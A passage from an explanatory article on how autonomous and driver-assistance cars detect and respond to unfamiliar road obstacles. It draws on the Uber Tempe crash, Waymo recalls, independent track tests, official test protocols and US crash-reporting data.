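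Uber later made a similar change to its software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified the object. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this version and reported that it would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 meters away and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The result is weak evidence about other cases because Uber already knew which crash it had to prevent.

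### A second without braking

The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds and about 22 meters before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because the experimental system raised false alarms that might have caused unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

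After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel only at the last moment. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

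Stopping from 43 mph within 22 meters takes a deceleration of about 8.4 meters per second squared. That exceeded Uber's limit but was below the 9.0 meters per second squared that police estimated the car could achieve on that road. If the brakes had taken effect 0.2 seconds after the software recognized the emergency, full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph.

Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The AEB slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other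 three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the software failed to brake because of deliberate design choices. Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

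### Chains, gates and a utility pole

Uber's software was experimental, but mature driverless cars have also hit things they may well have detected. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, equips its cars with lidar, radar and cameras. Its recall filings are brief but sometimes show which step failed.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. The 16 collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody. Waymo had already updated every car before it filed the recall in May 2025.

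The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It does not give the number of collisions with each cause, and its cause field is marked "not reported". A hanging chain is thin enough for most laser pulses to miss, so poor detection is a plausible explanation for hitting one, but it is less convincing for a closed gate. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that several incidents in its wider inquiry involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

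A later incident points more clearly to the car's response. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Los Angeles in July 2025, about seven months after the update reached the whole fleet. The car stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then drove forward and touched it at 2 mph. It must have detected the arm to stop for it. The software may then have lost track of the arm or wrongly concluded that the way was clear. NHTSA closed its investigation that month, citing Waymo's recalls and its own data analysis, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

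The utility-pole recall gives more detail. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, again leaves the cause field blank but lists four conditions that had to occur together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
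- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The software could score the pole only if it had detected the pole as an object. If so, the car hit the pole because the software underestimated the danger. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

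### Other Waymo recalls

Waymo's first recall of 2024 followed two collisions in which, as in the Tempe crash, the software detected an object but predicted the wrong path for it. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. Both contacts were minor. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so an error that was very rare per mile happened twice when two cars encountered the same tow truck.

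In April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the car's response rather than its detection. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while developing a permanent fix, restricted where and when they could drive if higher-speed roads were likely to flood.

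Construction zones have been harder to fix. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving.

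The problem came back within months, with eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and stopped using freeways until it had a fix. At the end of November, it still didn't have one.

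To stay out of these closed lanes, a car needs software that interprets a row of cones as a lane closure. Better obstacle detection would not have kept the cars out, because the space between two cones is empty. An occupancy network that marks it as empty is correct, as is a free-space network that finds clear asphalt there.

### What a filled voxel leaves out

A plastic bag, a strip of tire tread, a steel ramp and a squirrel can all fill about the same few voxels in a lane, but they require different responses.

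| Object | Reasonable response | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | Keep driving | It is soft and light |
| Tire tread | Pass over it between the wheels, or change lanes | Its height compared with the car's ground clearance |
| Steel ramp | Stop or change lanes | It is rigid and can damage the underside or lift the car |
| Squirrel | Slow down | It will probably move |

The occupancy probability is enough to answer only one of the questions in the last column, the one about height, and only if the voxels are fine enough. The planner also needs information about what the object is, or at least what it is made of. An occupancy network detects objects without a list of classes, but choosing the car's response still requires some kind of classification.

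*Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), a patent application by engineers at Waymo filed in 2016, describes one way to decide whether a car can drive over a detected object. The engineers started from the problem that autonomous vehicles often stopped abruptly or swerved for things they could have driven over. The proposed software first removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from the list of detected objects. It can also remove anything outside the car's lane or too tall to drive over. A classifier then uses characteristics such as size, density, reflectivity and texture to estimate whether the car can safely drive over each remaining object, and the software compares the result with a threshold.

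The classifier is trained on examples labeled drivable or not drivable, without object names, so it could in principle classify objects that nobody has listed. Software can produce these labels automatically by checking whether the car itself or other vehicles drove over the object. But drivers also run over things by mistake, so unless someone checks for damage, a ramp that several drivers failed to notice could enter the training data as drivable.

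Ferguson and colleagues also rely on the usual object classes in the first step, so if the perception system fails to recognize a person lying in the road, that person stays on the list of things the car might drive over. The height limit would not help much, since a person lying down may be no taller than a piece of debris.

A patent application shows what engineers considered but doesn't establish how the cars work now. The crash into the utility pole suggests that Waymo's 2024 software differed in some way from the design in the application, because a height limit should have ruled out driving over a pole. But the software's damage score seems to have served a similar purpose, and the crash shows that a car can hit an object it has detected when such a score is wrong.

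### Driving over, braking or swerving

Needless braking also injures people, so the simplest policy, braking for every filled voxel, has its own risks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 because they sometimes braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by the cars had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. Three of them caused injuries.

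Swerving can be riskier still. From 2011 through 2014, nearly 37% of deaths in US debris crashes resulted from a driver swerving to avoid an object, according to AAA (2016). That figure excludes drivers who swerved safely, so it doesn't measure the risk of swerving.

A planner can compare its choices by expected loss, which is the loss from each possible outcome times its probability, added up. Suppose a car on a highway detects a low object that is either a plastic bag or a steel ramp, and let p be the probability that it is a ramp. The numbers below are invented, with the loss from hitting a ramp at full speed set at 100.

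- Driving over a bag costs nothing, so driving on has an expected cost of 100p.
- Braking hard carries a 5% risk that the car behind will hit this one, at a cost of 60. The expected cost is 3, provided the car can stop in time.
- Swerving carries a 2% risk of a crash that costs 500, so its expected cost is 10.

If the car can stop in time, it should brake whenever the chance of a ramp is above 3%. Swerving is never the best choice.

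If the car detects the object too late to stop, braking hard still lowers the impact speed, which reduces the loss in a collision with a ramp from 100 to 40. The expected loss from braking is then 3 + 40p.

| Chance that the object is a ramp | Drive over | Brake, detected early | Brake, detected late | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 3 | 23 | 10 |

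When a car detects an object late, driving on is best below 5%, braking is best between 5% and 17.5%, and swerving is best above 17.5%. Swerving, the riskiest maneuver, therefore becomes worthwhile in cases where the car could have braked instead if it had detected the object earlier.

Whether the car should brake or swerve also depends on traffic. If nobody is behind, braking does almost no harm, so the car should slow down even for an object that is probably a bag. If another vehicle is alongside, swerving becomes far more dangerous.

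This calculation is only as accurate as p. If nearly all the low objects in the training data are bags, shadows and flattened cardboard, a network may learn to assign any low object a very small probability of being solid. A planner could then calculate correctly and still drive over a metal ramp that the perception system had detected. This is one possible explanation for the Tesla crash in California.

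### End-to-end driving networks

The calculation above assumes a planner that receives a list of objects or a grid and applies rules to it. An end-to-end driving network replaces some or all of these steps. It takes in camera images and the route and outputs a path or steering and braking commands. Tesla has described FSD as end-to-end since version 12.

Developers usually begin by training such a network to imitate people. For each recorded moment, the training software compares the network's path with the one the human driver took and penalizes the difference. Developers can also attach extra outputs to the same network, such as an occupancy grid, and add their errors to the penalty:

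L = L_path + λ · L_occupancy

Here λ sets the weight of the occupancy errors. Both outputs share the network's early layers, so learning to predict occupancy tends to make these layers represent solid objects, which may also improve the path.

But in the simplest version of this design, the path does not depend on the finished occupancy grid. An engineer could disconnect the grid output after training without changing how the car drives. The grid may therefore mark part of the lane as occupied while the network produces a path straight through it. If the obstacle appears on the car's screen, some part of the network has detected it, but the driving output may not have used that information.

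Training a network to imitate recorded driving also teaches it little about debris. Suppose one recording in 100,000 shows a large object in the lane, and the network's error there is 100 times the average. That recording contributes about 0.1% of the total penalty, so training puts little weight on correcting the error. Developers can counter this by using rare recordings more often in training, simulating obstacles, or adding a direct penalty for paths that cross occupied space.

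End-to-end networks have an advantage with unusual objects. A conventional design discards information each time one module passes its output to the next, as when Uber's software erased Herzberg's past movements because it had reclassified her. An end-to-end network has no such handovers, and it can use faint evidence that a detector's threshold would have removed. It can also learn from human drivers to slow down for a ladder and drive through a drifting bag, without anyone writing a rule for either. But engineers cannot easily find out whether it has learned this, or what it would do about an object that no driver in the recordings encountered.

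### A separate check on the path

Developers can keep the end-to-end network and add a separate check on its proposed path. The check moves an outline of the car along that path through the occupancy grid. If the outline crosses space that is probably occupied, the check rejects the path and either requests another or applies the brakes.

The check needs a rule for combining many uncertain voxels. The obvious one is the probability that at least one voxel on the path is filled:

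P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This rule fails on a long path. If the car's outline passes through 1,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of being filled, P is 63%, so the check would reject an empty road. The formula also assumes that errors in different voxels are independent, but neighboring voxels tend to be wrong together. A more practical rule rejects a path only if several adjacent voxels each exceed a threshold such as 50%. This makes the check more likely to miss small objects, which may fill only one or two voxels.

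False alarms must be extremely rare. If the check runs ten times a second and wrongly rejects one path in a million, the car will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring three rejections in a row would prevent many of these errors but delay the response to a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 6 meters.

The Volvo system that Uber switched off was a check of this sort, although it detected particular classes of object rather than occupied space. It had its own sensors and software, so a mistake in Uber's tracking would not have affected it. A check that uses the occupancy output of the same end-to-end network gives less protection, because if the shared layers miss an object, both the path and the check will be wrong.

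A check that vetoes every path through occupied space will make the car brake for plastic bags and exhaust fumes. If designers restrict the check to objects known to be dangerous, it will again depend on a list of classes and ignore anything missing from that list, as Xiaomi's AEB ignored barriers. A reasonable compromise is for the check to brake gently for any occupied space, and brake hard only for objects that are tall or that several sensors confirm.

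### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model might supply the missing knowledge. Faster software would pick out a region containing something unfamiliar, and the model would answer questions about it, such as whether it is rigid or likely to move. Such models are trained on large collections of text and images, so they may have learned that ladders are hard and bags are light even if the driving data contains no ladders.

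The multimodal language model that Xia and colleagues used to label unusual road objects named about 90% of them correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people at recognizing objects in strange poses. But these results do not show that either model would choose the right response to an object. A "box" may be empty cardboard or a crate full of tools, and often no image can show which.

Speed is the other difficulty. These models usually write an answer one piece of a word at a time, so a long explanation takes longer than a yes or no. Even SAM 3, which writes no text, took about 0.6 seconds per moment of driving in Deniz and Koçyiğit's tests.

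Suppose a car traveling at 110 km/h detects an unfamiliar object 100 meters ahead, and a model needs two seconds to identify it. If the car keeps its speed during those two seconds, it covers 61 meters and then needs another 47 to stop with hard braking, so it hits the object. If it instead brakes at an ordinary 3 meters per second squared during that time, it covers 55 meters and then needs only 30 more to stop with hard braking, which leaves it 15 meters short of the object. If the model identifies the object as a plastic bag, the car has lost some speed but has not braked hard in front of the traffic behind it.

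A slow model is therefore still useful if the car starts to slow down before the model finishes. It may be most useful for closed lanes, where signs and rows of cones often give the car more time than a single piece of debris. Waymo's June 2026 remedy used the same principle, but with people instead of a model. The updated software slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and Waymo enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one.

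## What track tests and crash records show

Published tests of occupancy networks measure what a network detects, not whether the car then stops. To check whether it stops, testers have to put an obstacle in front of a finished car. Crash records cover far more driving than any test but seldom identify the object the car hit.

### Dongchedi's highway test

The largest public test of this kind appeared in July 2025. Dongchedi, a car-information platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, closed 15 kilometers of two-lane highway and drove 36 cars toward staged hazards with driver assistance on. The cars traveled at around 120 km/h, according to Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests*. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, at first presented the test as a joint project. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*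 (Luo, 2025) reports that CCTV later edited its post to credit only Dongchedi.

The cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). The table's descriptions of the hazards come from Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test*. Its results come from a YouTuber's summary of Dongchedi's video, as reported in Thompson's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars* (2025).

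| Hazard | What the car had to avoid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead suddenly changes lanes | A stopped car | 14% passed |
| Roadworks | A closed lane with signs and mannequins | Seven cars named as passing |
| Roadworks at night | A truck partly blocking the open lane | 47% passed |
| Recent crash at night | An unlit car standing across two lanes | 27% passed |
| Aggressive merge | A car cutting across from an on-ramp | A small number passed |
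| Wild boar | A dummy boar crossing the highway | One car passed |

In four of these six scenarios the hazard was a car or a truck, and every driving detector has classes for both. The stopped car that most cars hit was ordinary, so a missing class cannot explain those failures. It came into view late, with traffic in the next lane, and the approaching car had to brake at once. The unlit car stood sideways in the dark, which is closer to the problem of unfamiliar poses, but it was still upright and recognizable.

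The boar is the only hazard that clearly falls outside a typical class list. Only a Tesla Model X avoided it. A Tesla Model 3 recognized the boar but did not slow down fast enough, according to Electrek, so at least one car failed after detection. In Dongchedi's separate city tests, 58% of cars stopped for a child who ran into the road, as Luo reports. City speeds are much lower, and a car going half as fast needs about a quarter of the braking distance, so the better result with the child may not mean that cars do better with listed classes.

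The two Teslas did best, each passing five of six tests. The Model 3 failed the boar test, and the Model X drove into the roadworks. Four cars passed three of six: the XPeng G6, the Aito M9, the Luxeed R7 and the Denza Z9GT. Xiaomi's SU7 passed one of five. Fifteen of the 36 cars passed none.

### Lidar, occupancy networks and late braking

Tesla's cars used only cameras, while some of the cars they beat also had lidar. The Leapmotor C10, which has lidar, drove into the back of the truck at night. The Aito M9, which TechNode describes as running the latest version of Huawei's system, failed the same test, although the cheaper Aito M7 passed it.

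A truck is large enough to return a dense cluster of lidar points at any distance that matters for braking, so the fault in these two cars was probably in the software that used the points. No one has published logs that would confirm this. The truck was made of foam, which reflects radar weakly unless the maker adds a reflective layer, so a car that required radar confirmation before braking may have been less likely to brake for it than for a real truck.

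Tesla's result shows that cameras were enough for most of these hazards in dry weather. It is not evidence that cameras are better than lidar, because the cars also differed in software, training data and braking, and Tesla had been selling driver assistance since 2014, before some of its competitors existed. Dongchedi ran none of the tests in heavy rain or fog.

The results show even less about occupancy networks, because Dongchedi tested whole cars and the carmakers did not disclose what software they ran. Tesla, Huawei, Li Auto and XPeng had all announced networks of this type by the end of 2023. If the tested cars used them, scores for cars with such networks ranged from five out of six for the Teslas to zero out of four for XPeng's P7+. Li Auto's L6 scored one out of six, and XPeng's G6 passed three.

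Some failures are easier to trace to the car's response. Many systems swerved toward an occupied lane, forced the neighboring car to react, then returned to their own lane and braked too late. In the test with the suddenly revealed car, the Xiaomi SU7 indicated that its AEB was activating, briefly stopped slowing down, then braked again and crashed. Electrek noted that several cars with good results in Dongchedi's earlier AEB tests did worse with driver assistance on. One possible reason is that the two systems conflict over control of the brakes, the problem Uber cited when it switched off Volvo's AEB.

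Dongchedi's driver often said that the cars were following the vehicle ahead too closely. At 120 km/h, each extra second of following distance gives a car another 33 meters to brake, even if its perception is no better.

Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety researcher interviewed in the video, blamed machine learning. He said of such rare situations, "You won't find them in any training dataset," and argued that rule-based systems would provide stronger failsafes. His argument supports adding a separate check on the path, but it applies better to the boar than to the stopped car, because stopped cars are common on highways.

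### How much a single run can show

Each car had one attempt at each hazard it faced. Luo also writes that every car faced every hazard, but 36 cars and six hazards would make 216 runs, and Dongchedi counted 183. According to Electrek, some cars were too damaged to continue, such as a Mercedes C-Class that lost its radar sensor in the boar test, and Dongchedi kept only the best car of each brand for some of the harder tests, such as the merge. The pass rates in those harder tests therefore describe a stronger group of cars than the rates in the others.

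With so few runs, luck greatly affects the scores. A system with a 70% chance of handling each hazard would pass five or six out of six about 42% of the time and three or fewer about 26% of the time, so two cars with identical systems could score five and three. The two Teslas, for example, had the same driver-assistance system, possibly in different versions, but failed different tests.

Luck probably doesn't explain Tesla's lead over the whole field, though. If Teslas had the field's average pass rate of 24%, the chance that two of them would together pass at least ten of twelve runs would be less than one in 10,000. This assumes the test was equally hard for every car, which critics disputed. Some bloggers complained that speed and following distance varied between models, and others alleged human interference or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all cars under the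 same conditions and had not meant to rank brands.

The YouTuber whose summary Thompson used also objected that carmakers in China claim their AEB works only up to about 120 km/h, and the tests exceeded that speed. This objection holds for some cars but not for the SU7, because Xiaomi claimed its AEB worked up to 135 km/h.

Results can vary between runs even with the same car and the same object, so a single run can be misleading. In March 2023, the video maker AI DRIVR placed a narrow box in front of a Tesla running version 11 of FSD. The car hit the box on the first run and avoided it on the next two, according to InsideEVs. It also did well with a loose wheel and a tire, even when the tire lay flat.

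### Plastic wrap, tire debris and a thrown dummy

Few other independent tests have used objects from outside the usual classes. The Chinese outlet D1EV ran one in Ningbo in 2025 and kept the route secret until the last minute so that carmakers could not prepare. One of its eight test sites had transparent plastic wrap stretched in the road. According to ArenaEV's *Buick's budget EV teaches tech titans a lesson in ADAS*, six of 17 cars detected the wrap, and all six had lidar. The Tesla Model 3 missed the wrap but passed at the other seven sites.

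ArenaEV concluded that camera-only systems could not detect the obstacle. A single run by one Tesla is weak evidence for that, but the result is consistent with how the sensors work. The road behind clear film is visible through it, so a camera can detect the film only from reflections and wrinkles, while a laser pulse that hits a wrinkle at the right angle may bounce back to the sensor. Having lidar was not enough, though, because the Maextro S800, a luxury sedan that also has lidar, failed the test.

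It is also debatable whether the behavior that counted as a pass was right, since plastic wrap is as soft and light as a plastic bag. The test measured whether the cars detected an almost invisible object, not whether they could choose the right response to it.

Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* covers more than 4,000 miles of everyday driving in a 2026 Model Y. Edmunds found that FSD would not make slight adjustments within the lane to avoid roadkill, tire debris or potholes. If the driver steered around them and turned the wheel a bit too far, the whole system switched off. Edmunds did not report how many objects the car met, or whether the software failed to detect them or treated them as safe to drive over. The finding still matters because tires are among the debris that cars hit most often.

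The main test of newer software was filmed in June 2026. AI DRIVR and David Moss, the owner who had crossed the country without intervening, had a human-sized dummy thrown into the path of a Model Y running FSD version 14.3.3. The car was traveling at 45 mph and braked hard, swerved and missed the dummy, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Avoided a Pedestrian Dummy at 45 mph* (2026). Erawish's *Tesla FSD Obstacle Test*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, relays a report that the car began to react within four video frames, or about 0.13 seconds. If that is right, the half-second software delay assumed earlier is too long for this version, and the shorter delay would reduce the stopping distance from 75 mph by about 12 meters.

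The same post reports that after the car had stopped and shifted into reverse, it tried to move again while the dummy lay in a blind spot low in front of the bumper, where this older Model Y has no camera. Stored grids from earlier frames help here only if the cameras recorded the object clearly and the software keeps the grids long enough.

Tesla promoted the footage as showing "superhuman reaction time". It is good evidence of quick reactions, but the object looked like a pedestrian, the most thoroughly trained class. A November 2025 track test of version 14.1.7 also used familiar hazards. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Swerves To Avoid A Sideswipe In This Test* (Nedelea, 2025) describes a Model 3 that left the pavement to avoid a car driving at it. The August 2026 report of a Tesla driving over a log involved an object much more like debris, but the car had an older computer and a reduced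 version of the software. No published test has repeatedly tested the newest full version on a varied set of unlisted objects.

### The targets in official tests

Unlike these videos, official tests are repeated under controlled conditions, but they mostly use a few standard targets. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, grades driver assistance out of 200 points. The collision targets in its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) are a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist and a pedestrian, so a vehicle can earn the top grade without being tested against debris, an animal or a barrier.

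The protocol includes a test similar to Dongchedi's stopped-car test. The tested car travels at 70 or 90 km/h, and the vehicle ahead leaves the lane two seconds before the tested car would reach the target. If the target is stationary, a car at 90 km/h has 50 meters left and needs about 44 to stop if it brakes hard after half a second. With the same two seconds at Dongchedi's speed of around 120 km/h, it would have 67 meters and need 72. A car could therefore pass the European test and fail a similar one in China with the same perception and brakes.

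Euro NCAP also has a "pothole test", which simulates a driver steering around something in the lane, without using an actual pothole. Testers set the car to 72 km/h with steering assistance on and steer briefly to one side. They measure how hard the system resists and whether it keeps working afterward. A car earns up to 25 points for letting the driver do this smoothly. This part of the protocol is meant to discourage the behavior Edmunds described, in which FSD shuts off when the driver steers around debris.

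Euro NCAP caps a system's points for assistance at its score for keeping the driver engaged, so a very capable system with weak driver monitoring scores low. In the 2025 ratings, under an earlier version of the rules, a Tesla Model S scored 94% for safety backup but 30% for assistance competence, and received a "moderate" grade overall, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*. Neither score measures how the car would respond to an unusual obstacle such as a mattress.

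Euro NCAP's separate tests of emergency braking have become more varied. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) adds "robustness layers", which vary the conditions of a standard test to make it more like real driving. It also allows for a target car turned at an angle to the lane, a small step toward testing unfamiliar poses. But the targets are again cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians.

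American tests have the same gap. NHTSA recently added pass/fail tests of driver assistance to its rating program. A later-built 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass them, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The tests cover blind spots, lane keeping and braking for pedestrians. None of them resembles the encounter with tire debris that Edmunds complained about in a car of the same model year, so the pass does not contradict that complaint.

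ASEAN NCAP, the rating program for Southeast Asia, goes further. Its 2026 protocols for driver assistance include a cow, a boar and a secondary collision, in which a car comes upon the scene of an earlier crash, as happened in Taiwan and Fontana. The program also scores cars on public roads, where a car may meet the same condition several times. The *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* requires assessors to drop the lowest 10% of the results for each condition, and at least one result, before averaging the rest. This keeps one unlucky run from lowering a car's score, but failures with unusual obstacles are also rare, so if a car handles nine encounters well and fails the tenth, the assessors discard the failure.

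China is moving from ratings to a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A carmaker can ignore a poor rating and keep selling the car, but it will have to meet the standard. The industry had asked for binding rules. After the Dongchedi test, Shao Mingfeng, an executive at the carmaker Voyah, said the test had exposed a common weakness in recognizing non-standard obstacles and called for mandatory national safety standards. How much the new standard corrects that weakness will depend on which objects its tests use and whether carmakers know them beforehand.

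That second condition is a problem for every official test. A published protocol has to specify its targets so that laboratories can repeat the test and carmakers can contest the result. Euro NCAP also asks manufacturers to predict how their cars will perform in each scenario before testing begins. But once a protocol specifies a boar, engineers can collect images of boars and train on them. The car may then pass because boars have been added to the classes it recognizes. To test whether a car avoids objects that nobody listed, a laboratory would have to choose them from a large and changing collection and keep the choice secret, as D1EV kept its route secret.

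### What US crash reports record

If occupancy networks help, collisions with unfamiliar objects should have become rarer since carmakers adopted them. The most detailed public records come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since June 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 or driverless system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window keeps companies from leaving out a crash because the system disengaged just before impact.

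For Level 2 cars, the order covers only fairly serious crashes, such as when someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. A June 2025 amendment removed crashes that qualified only because the car needed a tow. So many collisions with debris never enter the data. Nobody was hurt when the Tesla hit the metal ramp in California, so Tesla did not have to report the crash unless an airbag went off.

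The report form has a field for what the car hit. Its options include various vehicles, pedestrians, animals, poles or trees, and "other fixed object", but not debris. A tire in the lane might appear as a fixed object, along with curbs, signs and guardrails, or under "other", with the details in the written narrative. An overturned truck would probably appear as a heavy truck, just like an upright one that the car had rear-ended. A count of fixed-object crashes would therefore include many collisions with familiar objects and miss some with unfamiliar ones.

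The narrative could settle these cases, but Tesla has routinely redacted it, along with the software version, as confidential business information. Waymo publishes its narratives, which is how outsiders know about the car that touched a closed barrier arm. A patient reader could count the objects in Waymo's reports, but the public data do not allow the same count for Tesla, which accounts for most of the Level 2 reports.

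Comparing companies is also unreliable because a company that collects less information reports fewer crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to Tesla automatically, whereas many other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer or the police contact them.

Even driverless fleets, which have to report much smaller collisions, produce too little data on debris. Fortune (2026) describes five crashes of Tesla's robotaxis between December 2025 and January 2026, more than a third of the total since the service began in Austin in June 2025. The fleet had covered about 700,000 miles. At the US average of one police-reported debris crash per 60 million miles, about 0.01 such crashes would be expected over that distance, so the fleet's records would most likely look the same whether its debris detection was excellent or terrible.

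### Why a falling crash rate would be hard to interpret

The total number of reported crashes is of little use without mileage, because a system that drives three times as far will have more crashes even if it has become safer. But even a correct rate combines the software's performance with the driver's. For a Level 2 car, the rate of collisions with obstacles is roughly:

crashes per mile = e · m · (1 − s)

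Here e is the number of obstacles the car meets per mile, m is the share of them the software would hit if the driver did not step in, and s is the share of those cases in which the driver steps in soon enough. Suppose the software would hit 10% of obstacles and drivers prevent 90% of those crashes. If better attention warnings raise the drivers' share to 95%, crashes fall by half, although the software has not improved. If the software instead improves so that it would hit only 5% of obstacles, but drivers come to trust it and prevent only 80% of those crashes, the crash rate stays the same.

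Several of these factors changed at Tesla over the same period. The company was already using its occupancy network when Elluswamy described it in June 2022, a year after NHTSA began collecting reports, so there is little earlier data for comparison. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to strengthen its driver-attention warnings through a recall. Within a few months, it was giving customers FSD version 12, an end-to-end system. Over these years, Tesla also changed its cameras and computers, and FSD spread from a small group of testers to many more drivers on different roads.

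The number of miles needed is also large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of debris crashes, researchers would need roughly 45 crashes before the change and 23 after it, over equal mileage. At one crash per 60 million miles, that is about 2.7 billion miles in each period. If only one debris crash in ten is serious enough for a Level 2 report, which is about the ratio of injuries to crashes in the AAA Foundation's estimate, each period would need 27 billion miles.

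Tesla's own published comparisons address different risks. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of statistics supporting exemptions from European vehicle rules, reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These collisions usually involve another vehicle, and FSD can delay a lane change until the next lane is clear, but it can't delay responding to an object in its own lane.

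Senator Markey's office (2026) criticized such figures in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA. Citing a Reuters investigation, the office wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". The office also faulted NHTSA for gaps in the data it collects. For obstacles in the road, the most useful addition to that data would be a record of each time a driver braked or steered to avoid something the software was about to hit. These near misses are far more common than crashes, and recording them would show how often the software fails, separately from how often the driver prevents a crash.
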